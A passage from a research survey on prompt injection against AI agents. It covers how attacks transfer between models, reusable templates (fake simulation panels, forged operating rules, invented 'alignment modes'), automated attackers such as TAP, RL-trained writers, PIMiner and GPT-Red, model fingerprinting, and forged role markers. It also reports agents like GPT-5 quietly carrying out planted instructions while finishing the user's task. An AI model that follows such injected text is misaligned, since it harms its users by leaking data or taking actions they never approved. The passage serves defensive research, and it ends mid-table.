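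Sonnet 3.7 fell for 20% of all cases but 90% of those that hijacked GPT-5. If the two models' failures were unrelated, these rates would be about the same, so the models shared a weakness to something in those cases, though it may not have been the wording. Each task had either a button or a link in a fixed place, and buttons accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures. When Korgul and colleagues compared buttons and links on one email task with the same 35 injections, Sonnet 3.7 clicked buttons 46% of the time and links 6%. Much of the apparent transfer between models may therefore come from the design of the page.

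The counting argument doesn't account for the Arena's results, because each Arena model had its own set of attacks, and counting alone doesn't explain why those that worked on Opus also worked on so many other models. The pattern would appear if attacks simply differed in strength, with stronger ones beating every model up to a higher level of resistance. Attacks that worked on Sonnet did better against Opus than those that worked on any other developer's model, which might reflect the two models' shared training. But Sonnet was also the second most resistant model, so differences in attack strength would produce the same result.

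Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop attacks on the most resistant agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. The Arena results support this, but the method takes many more attempts. At the contest's average rates, one success took about 200 attempts on Opus and 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extra work makes sense for an attacker who wants to reach many products or doesn't know which model a target runs, but one with a single weak target would do better to attack it directly.

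### Templates that worked almost everywhere

Some participants found attacks they could reuse by changing only a few words. To identify these, Gray Swan converted every successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped attacks with nearly identical lists. Five groups each covered at least three scenarios.

| Type of template | Scenarios | Models | Successful attacks | Written by |
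|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that the conversation is a simulation, with a fake control panel | 21 | 9 | 63 | One person |
| A formal document announcing new operating rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | One person |
| Rules laid out with lines and emojis to look important | 7 | 6 | 18 | One person |
| Invented "alignment modes" that change how rules apply | 5 | 5 | 6 | One person |
| Harmless material, such as a job application, followed by commands | 3 | 9 | 19 | Nine people |

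The simulation template worked in about half of the scenarios and on models from several developers. Gray Swan takes this as further evidence that models share a weakness in instruction following. But the counts record only where some version of a template succeeded, not how often it failed.

For most of the contest, successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, but the totals for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 jumped when participants discovered widely reusable templates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL and Meta's SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injections, also had steeper rises between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly for the same reason. Since one person wrote all the attacks in each of the first four groups, participants seem to have reused their own discoveries across models more than they copied one another's. All of this happened within a few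 weeks, but Gray Swan plotted successes against attempts, not dates, so the curves don't show whether reuse took hours or days.

An attack's general technique mattered less than how well the attacker carried it out. Gray Swan used language models to sort the attempts into 27 techniques, whose success rates ranged only from 1.6% for emotional appeals to 4.3% for fake reasoning. In the transfer experiment, fake reasoning worked 27% of the time, compared with around 30% for imitation role markers, forged conversation turns and ready-written tool calls. Gray Swan suggests this is because models use different formats for reasoning. That would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that forged reasoning works through its style, but a gap of about three points is weak evidence.

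Even a good template may need adjusting to the application. In two TRAP tasks, Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of each injection so that it mentioned what the user had asked for, for example "meeting details" in place of "content". Successes across the six models rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 in the calendar task and from 14 to 35 in the food delivery task. Successes against GPT-5 rose only from one to two. Most of the other models became much more vulnerable on at least one task, so testing only generic wording may underestimate the danger from an attacker who can guess what users will ask.

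### Newer models on fixed attacks

The models in the Arena and TRAP are now at least a year old, and not all later models do better. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 older and newer models as agents that work through a computer's command line. The benchmark combines 40 tasks, such as repairing code or deploying software, with 56 harmful goals, such as stealing credentials. The attack text is placed in files, settings or program output that the agent encounters while working. In 26,220 runs without defences, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average.

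Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 (12.6%) than against GPT-5 (26.3%). Google's small models became less resistant, with the success rate rising from 17.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary step in the user's task and carried out both. It finished the requested work in 94.3% of attacked runs, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

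The lowest figure, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. The figure is also based on a language model's judgments of the transcripts, and human reviewers found that this judge tended to miss successful attacks. Sonnet's rate was 11.4% when measured by automatic checks for actual damage.

Nguyen and colleagues also changed only the harness, keeping the model, task and attack the same. They took attacks that had worked in their simple test harness and replayed them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked again. Changing the harness seems to stop more attacks than moving from one weak model to another did in the Arena. But the Arena's repeats suggest that some of the 456 would have failed on a second try even in the original harness, so the change of harness probably explains only part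 of the drop.

### What developers now report

Gray Swan has since held more competitions and updated its benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan chose because they transferred well. Models included in a competition usually do worse on its attacks than other models do, because participants tailor the attacks to them. This difference is evidence that some of an attack's strength is specific to the model it was written for. Anthropic therefore reports only on models that were not included, so every figure is a transfer rate.

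An attacker given 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Claude Opus 5. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Old attacks therefore still carried over to many new models in 2026. The comparison between developers is imperfect because Gray Swan tested Claude with its general safety filters but without its dedicated injection defences, while it tested the other models as offered to the public, with whatever protections that includes.

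The same models get very different results when the attacks change. The table gives Anthropic's results with step-by-step reasoning on and injection defences off. The last column shows results against an automated attacker that trained on the same scenarios used in the test.

| Model | Competition attacks, 15 tries | Browser attacks written on Claude Opus 4.7, per attempt | Coding attacks by a trained attacker, per attempt |
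|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 2.64% | 56.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.09% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 6.04% | 86.87% |

Anthropic calls the test with the trained attacker a stress test because a real attacker would rarely have the same advantages. But a low score on attacks borrowed from other models is weak evidence of how well a model will resist someone who works on it directly. Anthropic's defences helped in both settings. They cut the trained attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 to 12.8%. With the strongest set of defences on, no browser attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, and only one succeeded against Fable 5.

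Other developers' figures are harder to compare because any gap between them would mostly reflect how each company tests. In OpenAI's August tests, run in its own environments, 3.77% of indirect attacks and about 0.05% of direct ones worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI had reported only on known attacks against connectors, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave a success rate of 31.5% for browser attacks without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

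Fable 5.1's results also show how an older model's weakness can affect a new product. When Anthropic's filters flag a request as risky cybersecurity work, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The trained attacker succeeded only through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. In the browser test, Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. The attacks had been written on Opus 4.7, so they may have carried over better to the next version of the same model, but the flagged requests may also have been unusually dangerous.

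Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, though early testing recorded about 60% fewer such blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An attack that works on Opus 4.8 may therefore still reach some people who think they are using Fable 5.2.

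## Automated attackers: how fast new attacks are found and how far they carry

In Anthropic's tests, a trained attack program beat Claude Fable 5.1 far more often than old competition attacks did. Such programs can find a new attack in hours, while the Arena took hundreds of people three weeks. Some also work on models they have never tried before, depending on what they produce. The oldest method searches for a string of tokens that pushes a model towards the desired output. Other methods have a language model write and rewrite messages, or train one until it writes effective messages at the first attempt.

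### Searching for tokens and searching for sentences

GCG, the white-box method behind many of the strings in the earlier transfer experiments, starts with arbitrary tokens placed around the attacker's instruction. It uses the model's weights to calculate a gradient, which estimates how much each token swap would raise the probability of the output the attacker wants. It then tests a batch of promising swaps on the model, keeps the best one and repeats. Hofer and colleagues used 15 tokens before the instruction and 15 after it, and tested 256 candidate swaps in each of 800 rounds, about 205,000 in all.

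TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) doesn't need the target model's weights. One language model writes several messages, the target agent responds to each, and another language model scores the responses from 1 to 10. TAP keeps the best messages, and the first model writes variations on them based on the agent's responses. With Hofer and colleagues' settings, a run tries at most about a hundred messages.

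They compared the two methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. A program checks whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. In each of the four settings, they paired five ordinary tasks with four attack goals, which gave 80 pairs in total. GPT-5 wrote the messages for TAP.

| Method | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 | Time per run |
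|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one case at a time | 23.0% | under 1% | 1.5 hours |
| GCG, one wrapper for all cases | 24.1% | under 1% | 21.9 hours |
| TAP, one case at a time | 44.6% | 4.5% | 0.6 hours |
| TAP, one wrapper for all cases | 45.2% | 4.7% | 2.4 hours |

GPT-5's weights are not public, so its GCG figures come from attack strings made on small open models. TAP attacked GPT-5 directly and still mostly failed. But when Hofer and colleagues ran each search four times, at least one of the universal attacks worked on GPT-5 for 30% of the pairs. Those attacks never worked in the travel setting, which the researchers had left out of the search.

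TAP's advantage on Qwen is surprising because GCG uses far more information about the model. But the gradient seems to have contributed little to GCG's results. When the researchers replaced it with random swaps and reran the Slack and office tasks, attacks succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. Access to a model's weights may therefore help an attacker less than expected, at least with this method.

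The quality of the model writing the attacks mattered much more. With GPT-5-mini as the writer, TAP's universal attacks worked only 10.7% of the time on Qwen and 0.4% on GPT-5. Safety training also interfered. At first, 37% of GPT-5-mini's searches ended with an empty message because it refused to write an attack, and in some others it wrote a message that warned the target not to trust it. Changes to the writer's instructions and to the scoring cut the empty messages to 2%. Because TAP depends on the quality of the writer, it should improve as language models do, without any change to the method.

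### How far GCG strings carried

Hofer and colleagues then tried the Qwen3-4B strings, unchanged, on seven other models.

| Model | Strings made for one case | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

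The test used only 20 of the 80 task pairs, which the researchers picked because a string had already worked on the source model. That is why the source model's own success rate is 61.3% here and 23.0% in the full comparison. Transfer rates across all 80 pairs would presumably be lower too. All the strings came from one small model, and strings optimised on several models at once might transfer better.

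Even so, the difference between the Qwen models and the rest is large. Size doesn't explain it, since about a quarter of the attacks still worked on the biggest Qwen model, which is nearly 60 times as large as the source. On Qwen3-32B, universal strings kept about three quarters of their success rate, while single-case strings kept two fifths. A string that has to work in many situations may depend less on the peculiarities of any one situation or of the model.

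### Training an attacker when every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, so that it doesn't need a new search for every case. The model writes an injected message, the target agent reads it, and a program checks whether the agent carried out the attack. The reward is one for a success and zero for a failure. Training adjusts the model's weights to make messages like the successful ones more likely.

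This only works if some messages succeed. The usual algorithm has the writer produce a group of $K$ messages for the same case and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If all of them fail, none is better than average and there is nothing to reinforce. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, express the share of useful groups as

$$\Lambda_K = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,1-(1-s(z))^K - s(z)^K\,\big]$$

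where $s(z)$ is the chance that one message works in case $z$ and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over the training cases. The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the messages fail and that all of them succeed. If each message has a 2% chance and $K$ is 10, about 18% of groups are useful. If the chance is zero, none are.

Automated attacks now have a success rate close to zero against robust models. Yin and colleagues used two established methods to train a small Qwen model as an attacker directly against GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, two versions of an OpenAI model from 2026. Neither method produced an attacker that succeeded in any of the tests.

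One remedy is to reward failed attacks that come close to working. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) had GPT-4o-mini compare each new text with the best one so far and judge which was more likely to work, so the model writing the attacks received a signal even when both had failed. That model had only 1.5 billion parameters and was allowed 260 tries per case. It succeeded in 58% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best handwritten template, but in only 11.5% on GPT-5-nano. The weakness of this approach is that GPT-4o-mini may misjudge what will work on the target.

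Yin and colleagues instead trained their writer on easier targets first, so that it had real successes to learn from. They started with GPT-5-nano, then moved to Luna and finally to Terra, which is more resistant than Luna. Before each stage, they checked whether the writer already succeeded occasionally against the next model. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, it failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. After training on Luna as well, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, which is too low for a useful attack but enough to begin training on Terra.

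The tests used 560 cases from AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. Results are given as ASR@10, the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts works. The full sequence reached 45.0% on Terra and 93.8% on Luna. Without the Luna stage, it reached 1.6% on Terra. Having Terra reason for longer hardly reduced the attacker's success rate, which was still 43.6% at the highest setting tested.

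Not every weak model works as the intermediate model. Training that began on GPT-4o-mini and then moved to Luna reached an ASR@10 of 1.4% on Luna, compared with 87.5% when it began on GPT-5-nano. One GitHub case illustrates the difference. Training on GPT-4o-mini had taught the writer to cancel the user's request in commanding language, which robust models learn to reject. Training on GPT-5-nano taught it to keep the request and add the attacker's action as an earlier step. The messages became calmer in the later stages, and the final one was the shortest.

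### Models the attacker had never tried

Yin and colleagues then used the attacker trained on Terra against other models without training it further. The table includes GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust version of GPT-5.6, which they tested separately from the main group of six.

| Target | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, specially trained to resist injections | 49.0% | 87.1% |
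| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% |

Without this training, the same Qwen writer scored zero on five of the six main models and 0.2% on Muse Spark, so the improvement came from the training. The benchmark's standard handwritten attack also scored zero on five of the six, and 3.6% on the specially trained Qwen model.

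The attacker did worse on Sol than on any model from another developer in the table, even though Sol belongs to the same family as Terra. For this kind of attacker, the target's resistance seems to matter more than its relationship to the model used in training. The main six models may also overstate how well attacks transfer to the strongest models, because three of them are "flash" models, a label developers usually give to their cheaper versions.

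Success was also concentrated in certain cases. On GPT-6 Luna, a single attempt worked 21.4% of the time, and ten attempts succeeded in 47.3% of cases. That second figure would have been about 91% if every case had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent. Much of the variation between cases depended on the type of task. Ten attempts on GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 80% of the GitHub cases, the type used in training, but in only 15% of the shopping cases. On DeepSeek, the type of task made almost no difference.

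The skill did carry over to AgentDojo, a benchmark not used in training. The Terra attacker reached 29.9% against Terra there, and an earlier version, trained only as far as Luna, reached 72.5% against Luna. Yin and colleagues also trained the attacker further against Muse Spark, which made it considerably more effective against that model.

### A library of strategies

An automated attacker can also learn from past attacks without changing any model's weights. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, a system that does this by keeping written notes. Claude Opus 4.7 attacks each case up to ten times and analyses each failure before trying again. After a round of cases, another instance of the model sorts the successful attacks by how they worked and writes a file on each strategy, with examples and known failures. For each new case, the system selects the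 three most relevant files for the attacker to read.

Wang and colleagues built the library by attacking GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then froze it and tested it on 21 held-out Arena scenarios and 30 held-out AgentDojo cases. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 76.2% of the Arena scenarios and 86.7% of the AgentDojo cases, and against GPT-5.1 in 61.9% and 53.3%. The system had not attacked either model before these tests.

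PIMiner succeeded less often against Sonnet 4.5 (42.9% and 40.0%), even though it had practised on that model, and against Claude Opus 4.5 it succeeded in only one case on each benchmark. This again suggests that a model's resistance matters more than whether the attacker has seen it before. The samples are small, though, so a single scenario would change an Arena figure by almost five percentage points.

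The notes also helped other models write attacks. When Wang and colleagues gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was using a simpler search to attack GPT-4o-mini, Gemini's success rate rose from 14% to 52%. An attacker could therefore share what a program has learned as a set of text files.

The library contained seven strategies, and two of them accounted for about 80% of the recorded successes. Some strategies did not work on every model. Forged conversation turns worked mainly on GPT-5-nano and failed on Haiku 4.5, while messages impersonating someone the agent already trusted appeared only among the successes against Sonnet 4.5. PIMiner selects files partly based on the target, which probably helps it handle these differences.

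The most common strategy presented the attacker's action as a step that the agent had to complete before it could continue with the user's task. Yin and colleagues' attack-writing model developed the same strategy, although its instructions didn't mention it. TAP also produced it against GPT-5, after claims of special authority, which had worked easily on Qwen, largely failed. Language models wrote the attacks in all three projects and may have known the idea from published work. But the strategy kept working on models from different developers, which makes it a good example of a technique that transfers between models even though each payload is new.

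### GPT-Red

OpenAI has trained an attacker on a much larger scale. It was already using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the Atlas browser in December 2025, and in July 2026 it described a successor, GPT-Red. The technical paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models.

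GPT-Red, the attacker, learns through self-play, training at the same time as the defenders. It receives a goal, such as leaking private data, and control of one part of what the defender will read, such as a web page or an email. It can test drafts on the defender and see its responses before submitting a final attack. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find others. Training them together also addresses the lack of reward, because both sides grow stronger together.

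In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often repeated one narrow type of attack. Training it against many defenders made it look for the particular weaknesses of each. Wallace and colleagues showed this by training an attacker against nine models, then trying the attacks it had found for one model on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, even though the attacker could break each model with an attack found for that model.

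GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios on a copy of the Arena with GPT-5.1 as the target, while human attackers succeeded in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). The human figure is probably an average over individual attacks rather than the crowd's combined result, since contestants in the original Arena beat even Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. GPT-Red could also test its draft attacks on the target many times. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

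One test targeted a working product, an AI agent that Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office to run a vending machine, take orders and set prices. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation of it, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The attack used forged information to make the message appear to come from an administrator. This was only one product, and the simulation closely resembled it, but the test shows that an attacker can develop an attack by trial and error elsewhere before using it on the real target.

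### Why strings fail where attacking models succeed

Hofer's and Yin's results seem to contradict each other. In Hofer's experiment, strings made on Qwen worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude. In Yin's, an attacker trained on one model broke six others in 21.8% to 95.4% of cases when allowed ten attempts. With one attempt, the range was 6.6% to 71.4%, so the number of attempts explains only some of the difference.

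The main difference is that Hofer and colleagues transferred a finished payload tuned to one small Qwen model, while Yin and colleagues transferred an automated attacker that writes new attacks. For each case, the attacker read the user's task and wrote up to ten new messages in ordinary language, so nothing in them had to suit the model it had trained on. It carried over a technique and the ability to adapt it to new situations. The experiment with nine defenders supports this explanation, since GPT-Red's finished attacks transferred less well than GPT-Red itself.

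An attack text can still work on other models without being changed. Chen and colleagues report that their learned texts worked on new tasks and on models from other families, and the human-written attacks that beat Opus in the Arena worked widely on other models. A person or a language model wrote all of these texts, unlike GCG's strings, which also came from a far weaker source model than Opus. No experiment has yet separated the effects of readable wording, a strong source model and writing a new attack for each case. Sending the messages written for Terra, unchanged, to the six other models would show how much writing new ones adds.

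### Training a model against the attacker

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models more resistant, and used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on its hardest test of direct injections as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red had found attacks with forged reasoning independently of Ye and colleagues. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on Sol.

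Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of its indirect injection attempts against GPT-5.6 in scenarios like those of the Arena. None of the original human attacks from the contest worked when the researchers replayed them. They had trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with entire types of task, such as coding. The model did worse on these harder tests, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. The training therefore carried over to unseen attacks and tasks, but far from completely.

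Yin and colleagues provide an independent check, because their attacker had no connection with GPT-Red. Its 7.3% success rate against Sol in ten attempts agrees with OpenAI's claim that Sol is robust. But the same attacker, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, broke Terra in 45.0% of cases and Luna in 93.8%. OpenAI's web page describes GPT-5.6 as highly resistant, but the only version it names is Sol. A company that uses Luna or Terra in its product shouldn't assume the same protection.

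Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks on versions up to GPT-5.2, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. An application maker that keeps an old model remains vulnerable to attacks that OpenAI has since trained newer models to resist.

### The cost of finding an attack

A GCG or TAP search for a single case starts from scratch, so an attacker with a hundred cases must run a hundred searches. A model trained to write attacks, or a library of strategies, takes a lot of work to build but then needs only a few attempts per case, even on a new model. These reusable tools favour attackers who target many products.

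Creating an automated attacker can be cheap. Wang and colleagues estimate that building PIMiner's library cost about $20, excluding Claude usage covered by a subscription. Their estimates add up to about $147 if the attacker pays for everything. They say that reinforcement learning typically requires 10,000 or more queries to the target, which can cost over $100 for a model like GPT-5. Costs are higher when the target is more expensive to query or harder to attack, and Yin and colleagues could not afford to train against Sol. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, and few organisations could afford to build an equivalent. However, the code for PIMiner and for the methods of Chen and Yin is public, so attackers with less money can build on it.

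An outsider's larger problem may be a lack of feedback. All these programs depend on feedback about whether an attempt worked, and someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually hears nothing back. The attacker would have to practise on a copy, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine. That copy would need a similar harness and, if possible, the same model, because Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks often stop working in a different harness.

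## What an attacker gains by knowing the model

An attacker who wants to practise on a copy of an application needs to know which model it runs. Researchers have developed several ways to identify the model, known as fingerprinting, but have done much less to measure how much this helps an attacker. In most work on fingerprinting, researchers argue that it helps but don't test the claim.

### Identifying a model from its answers

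An attacker can ask a chatbot which model it is, but the system prompt may tell it to give another name. LLMmap, which Dario Pasquini and two colleagues published in 2025, instead sends eight fixed questions and passes the answers to a classifier trained on known models. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMmap was right more than 95% of the time across 42 model versions.

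That figure is probably too high for many commercial products. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) tested LLMmap on 12 models behind 18 sets of application instructions, such as those of a shopping assistant or a database helper. With 27 models to choose from, LLMmap picked the right one 36.6% of the time. Filters can also block its questions. A jailbreak detector rejected four of the eight, and a filter for off-topic requests rejected 133 of the 144 pairings of a question with an application.

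With AdaptPrint, an attacker guesses which model an application uses by asking harmless questions on the application's subject. The attacker first puts the same question to the application and to every candidate model. The attacker then gives each candidate the first part of the application's answer to continue, and compares the result with the rest of that answer. Finally, the attacker asks all of them a follow-up question about the same answer. The guess is the candidate whose responses best match the application's in meaning and wording. The long shared passage leaves less room for the hidden system prompt to influence what comes next.

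With three starting questions, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time and in the top three 90.3% of the time. With one question, it was right between 56% and 66% of the time. The candidates included no Claude models, and the GPT and Gemini models were mostly cheap or old versions, so the results may not hold for the models behind the most capable agents.

### Identifying a browsing agent from its clicks

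An attacker who owns a web page can watch what a browsing agent does there, even if the agent never answers the attacker's questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues added a small tracking program to pages on Wikipedia and Amazon that recorded each click, scroll and key press, and the time between them. They had 14 models do research and shopping tasks, trained a classifier on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

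They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision, $P$, is the share of sessions labelled as a certain model that really came from it. Recall, $R$, is the share of that model's sessions that the classifier found. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a classifier finds 90% of a model's sessions, but only half of the sessions it attributes to that model came from it, its F1 score is about 0.64. A high F1 score requires both percentages to be high.

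The paper's headline figure of 96% is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the tasks, while random guessing would score about 7%. Scores ranged from 66% to 75% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 68% to 92% for GPT-5.4.

The classifier relied mostly on timing, such as how long an agent paused before acting and how much the pauses varied. Random delays lowered the accuracy of a classifier that hadn't been trained on them, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of that accuracy. The classifier also needed a fairly long visit. Its average score was 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.72 after a hundred, so an agent that reads one page and leaves reveals little about which model it runs on.

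Changing the harness had a much larger effect. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated the experiment with six of the models in a second harness, which supplied the text of each page as well as screenshots. A classifier trained and tested on the same harness scored about 0.8. When they trained it on one harness and tested it on the other, it scored between 0.10 and 0.21, close to the 0.17 expected from guessing. Training on recordings from both raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81.

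An attacker would therefore need recordings from every harness that visitors are likely to use. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia also did badly on Amazon, and vice versa, but this matters less because attackers can collect recordings on the site where they plan to attack. The classifier had more trouble recognising that a visitor was running a model missing from the recordings, and did only moderately better than chance for most models.

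Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks often fail when moved to another harness. This may not protect users much, because an attacker would want to identify the harness as well as the model.

### Identification from effects alone, and false fingerprints

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) describe a defensive method for identifying the models behind AI hacking agents that they can neither question nor observe directly. They set up fake services that appear to hold valuable credentials and wait for agents to attack. To get the credentials, an agent has to state its model while connecting and then write a few texts, such as a record of the change it wants to make. The system accepts the stated name if it looks valid. Otherwise, a classifier compares the agent's writing with samples from known models.

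With 15 candidate models, combining the name a model gives for itself with a classifier's guess from its writing identified the right model 90% to 92% of the time on two services. These figures don't show how well the writing works alone. When the researchers told six of the models to give false names, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the models.

The services can also reveal the harness. Some harnesses mask passwords before the model sees them, so an agent that tries to log in with a masked password must be running in one of these. Others time out on slow requests after a characteristic delay. Such clues identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. A hostile website could set similar conditions for the agents of ordinary users, who would have no reason to conceal anything.

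Fingerprints can also be faked. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, consider a provider that charges for a strong model but secretly serves a weak one. The provider fine-tunes the weak model to answer a customer's identification questions as the strong one would. They analyse a simplified case in which each model is a single matrix of weights, $\mathbf{W}$ for the strong model and $\mathbf{W}'$ for the weak one. The fine-tuning adds a correction $\mathbf{AB}$ of limited rank $r$, which makes it cheap. The smallest average error the provider can achieve is bounded by

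$$\inf_{\mathbf{A},\mathbf{B}} \mathbb{E}\big[\|\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{W}'+\mathbf{AB})\mathbf{x}\|^2\big] \le \|\mathbf{W}-\mathbf{W}'\|^2 \sum_{i=r+1}^{d}\lambda_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ represents a question, $d$ is the number of dimensions in that representation, and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the questions vary in the $i$-th direction, with directions ordered from most to least variation. The correction can handle $r$ directions, so only variation in the remaining ones counts toward the sum. A short list of similar questions varies in few directions, which makes the sum small and the imitation good. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a correction this limited cannot make the weak model match the strong one on every possible input, so a wide range of questions should still reveal the imitation.

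They report that weak models tuned this way consistently passed several fingerprinting methods and remained useful for normal work. An application maker could in principle use the same trick to mislead attackers. But that would require fine-tuning the model, which most makers rent from someone else, and it wouldn't stop an attack that works on many models.

### Training against the right model

Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that identifying the model behind a visiting agent would help an attacker in two ways, though they test neither. The attacker could choose from attacks already known to work on that model, or start the search for a new one much closer to success. The attacker's website could also show the attack only to agents running that model, so that anyone inspecting the page with a different one would find nothing wrong.

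Yin and colleagues came closest to measuring this gain. They took the attack-writing model they had trained up to GPT-5.6 Terra, trained it further against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and then tried it on Muse Spark 1.3, a newer version it had never attacked.

| Target | Before the extra training: one attempt | Before: ten attempts | After: one attempt | After: ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 61.9% | 82.3% |
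| Muse Spark 1.3 | 6.7% | 22.0% | 45.4% | 73.9% |

The attacker's extra training used only GitHub tasks, but its single-attempt success rate against Muse Spark 1.2 also rose in shopping tasks, from 5.1% to 45.1%. The training therefore improved its attacks on more than one kind of application.

Meta had announced that version 1.3 was better at resisting injections. The original attacker's success rate against it fell by about half, while the success rate of the attacker trained on version 1.2 fell by just over a quarter. If this is typical, an attacker doesn't need to identify the exact version of a model, and a developer that tests an update only with general attacks will overestimate the improvement.

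The main results don't show how much of the gain came from practising on the right model. The attacker also received an extra round of training, which might have made it better against any model, and no attacker in those results had the same extra round against a different model.

Before the Muse experiment, the round of training against Terra had raised the attacker's single-attempt success on GPT-5.6 Luna only from 66.3% to 69.6%, so more training against another model doesn't always add much. This is only a hint, because the attacker had already practised on Luna and had less room to improve there. A fairer test would train one copy of the attacker against Muse Spark and another for equally long against a different model, such as Gemini, and then try both on Muse Spark.

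Some attacks that OpenAI's program found, and some of PIMiner's strategies, worked mainly on one model, so at least part of the gain is probably specific to the target. An attacker who knows the model can avoid wasting attempts on attacks that work mainly on other models.

An attacker who knows the model can also rehearse, since anyone can rent most of the models that application makers use. Failed attempts happen in the attacker's own account, where the application maker can't see them, though the model's provider might. But an attacker who knows only the model's name doesn't know which tools the agent has or what its instructions are. GPT-Red had that information when it rehearsed for the vending machine.

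### Forging a model's role markers

The role markers in a model's input allow a more direct comparison. Each model family has its own markers, and developers of open models publish theirs. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) placed an ordinary injected instruction between forged markers inside a tool result, so that it looked as if the tool result had ended and the developer or user had started to speak. They then tried each model's markers on the other models, keeping the instruction the same.

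The table shows success rates on three of AgentDojo's settings. The last column is the average for markers taken from five or six other models.

| Target | No markers | The target's own markers | Other models' markers |
|---|---|---|---|
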